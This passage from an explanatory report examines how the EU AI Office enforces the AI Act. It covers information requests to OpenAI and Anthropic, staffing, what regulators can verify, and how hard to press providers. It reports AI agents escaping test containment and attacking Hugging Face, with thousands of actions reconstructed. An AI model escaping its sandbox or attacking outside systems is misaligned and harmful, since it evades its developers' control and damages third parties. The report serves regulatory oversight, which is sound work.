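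The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies and how the developers had changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that each company received two requests and that their replies arrived on 24 November. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

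By December 2026 the Commission had not announced any evaluation of a model under Article 92, any required measure under Article 93 or any fine under Article 101. On 2 December it sent requests to Google, Apple and Meta about apps that create fake nude images, but it used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

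It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers the escaped agents. The Act largely exempts research and testing before release, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts therefore think the Act does not apply. A Commission official replied that the Office will not apply the rules to the testing itself, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example, but the Commission was still asking the companies whether any European organisation had been affected.

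Another route would be Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is stronger for a model that was already on sale when it escaped than for one that existed only inside the company, because the provider of a model on sale already had those duties.

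### Who does the checking

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The same week, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit, which is probably the same as the safety team, at 36. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

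Whether 38 people are enough depends on what they have to do. Suppose an evaluation takes four people 20 business days for each of the Code's four fixed risks, or 320 person-days. If each person works 220 days a year, the team has about 8,400 person-days, so it could evaluate several models a year and still have time to read Model Reports. Developing new tests would strain the team more. AISI's Zero Energy range alone took five months to build.

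The Office can also draw on outside expertise. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* introduces a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems. The Commission has also invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including a contract for evaluating agents. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely only on what providers told it.

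Three channels bring in information from outside:

- People who work with a provider of models or systems can report possible violations through a whistleblower tool.
- Downstream providers can report the provider of the model they build on.
- Anyone can complain about the AI systems that the Office supervises, mainly those whose maker also developed the underlying model.

The CV product's provider could use the second channel if the language model's provider refused to supply the required documentation. A rejected applicant could not use the third channel, because the CV product and the model come from different companies, and national authorities supervise such products.

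### What the Office can verify for itself

Full access to a model would let the Office check some of a provider's claims much better than others.

| The provider's claim | What the Office can check | What it needs from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| The model completes 38% of laboratory-planning tasks | Repeat the test, with better tools if necessary | Access to the model |
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Try to get round the safeguards | Access to the model |
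| Training took 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Count the parameters | The number of training tokens and records of other runs |
| The summary of training data is complete | Look for memorised text in the model's answers | Records of the data |
| No agent escaped during testing | Ask possible victims | Complete test logs |
| Criminals will make 200 attempts a year | Compare the figure with crime statistics | Usage logs, if they exist |
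| The remaining risk is acceptable | Examine the reasoning | The limit the provider chose |

Checking the compute figure can depend heavily on the provider's records. The Office could count the invented model's 100 billion parameters. But if the provider had trained it on 17 trillion tokens and reported 15 trillion, the main run would have used 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 9.0 × 10²⁴, and the model would be above the threshold for systemic risk. The Office could not detect the missing tokens directly from the weights, though a whistleblower might disclose them.

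Rare incidents are just as hard to find from outside. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic discovered its three cases by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs. If each case was a single run, an inspector who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of them. Victims can supply independent evidence, but only if they notice the attack. Hugging Face did so when it reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents that attacked it.

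The Office's own tests have the same limits as the provider's, so the Office can more easily show that a capability estimate is too low than confirm that the model is safe.

The last row of the table is the hardest to check because the model has no intended purpose. The Office can challenge a weak justification for the provider's limit, but neither the Act nor the Code sets a figure to use instead. The Office has even less basis for judging ordinary quality, because the rules for models set no minimum for it.

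### How hard to press

Shortly before the Commission's powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to its leaders asking them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably influence enforcement for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks, and not to wait for a major incident. The August requests only partly matched this advice, because most recipients were probably asked only about training data.

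Christoph also favours early action and cites the Digital Services Act as a precedent. Its duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they made platforms take the law more seriously. He does not measure this effect, and he notes that the team enforcing the Act was larger and could draw on years of experience with competition cases.

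Some of industry's objections have been about procedure. In April, CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, said the draft rules on evaluations and fines "would benefit from significant improvements". The final rules let providers object to an expert who lacks the required independence or skill. They also let the Commission demand a model's weights and source code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

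The US government's objection is political. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". He was not talking about the AI Act, but OpenAI and Anthropic are also American, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against them to increase the tension. The threat may make enforcement riskier for the EU, but it doesn't affect whether a provider has assessed its model properly.

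The Commission has the strongest case for using its powers early when it requests information or access to models. Larger providers had been slow to share information voluntarily, and a refusal is easy to prove. Fining a company for accepting too much risk would be much harder to defend. If the provider in the ransomware example had accepted €12 million of expected losses a year, the Commission would have to argue that this was too much, even though the law sets no limit. Binding commitments could avoid that argument in some cases. For example, a developer whose agents had escaped could promise to isolate its tests better and let outsiders inspect the logs, and the Commission could enforce that promise.
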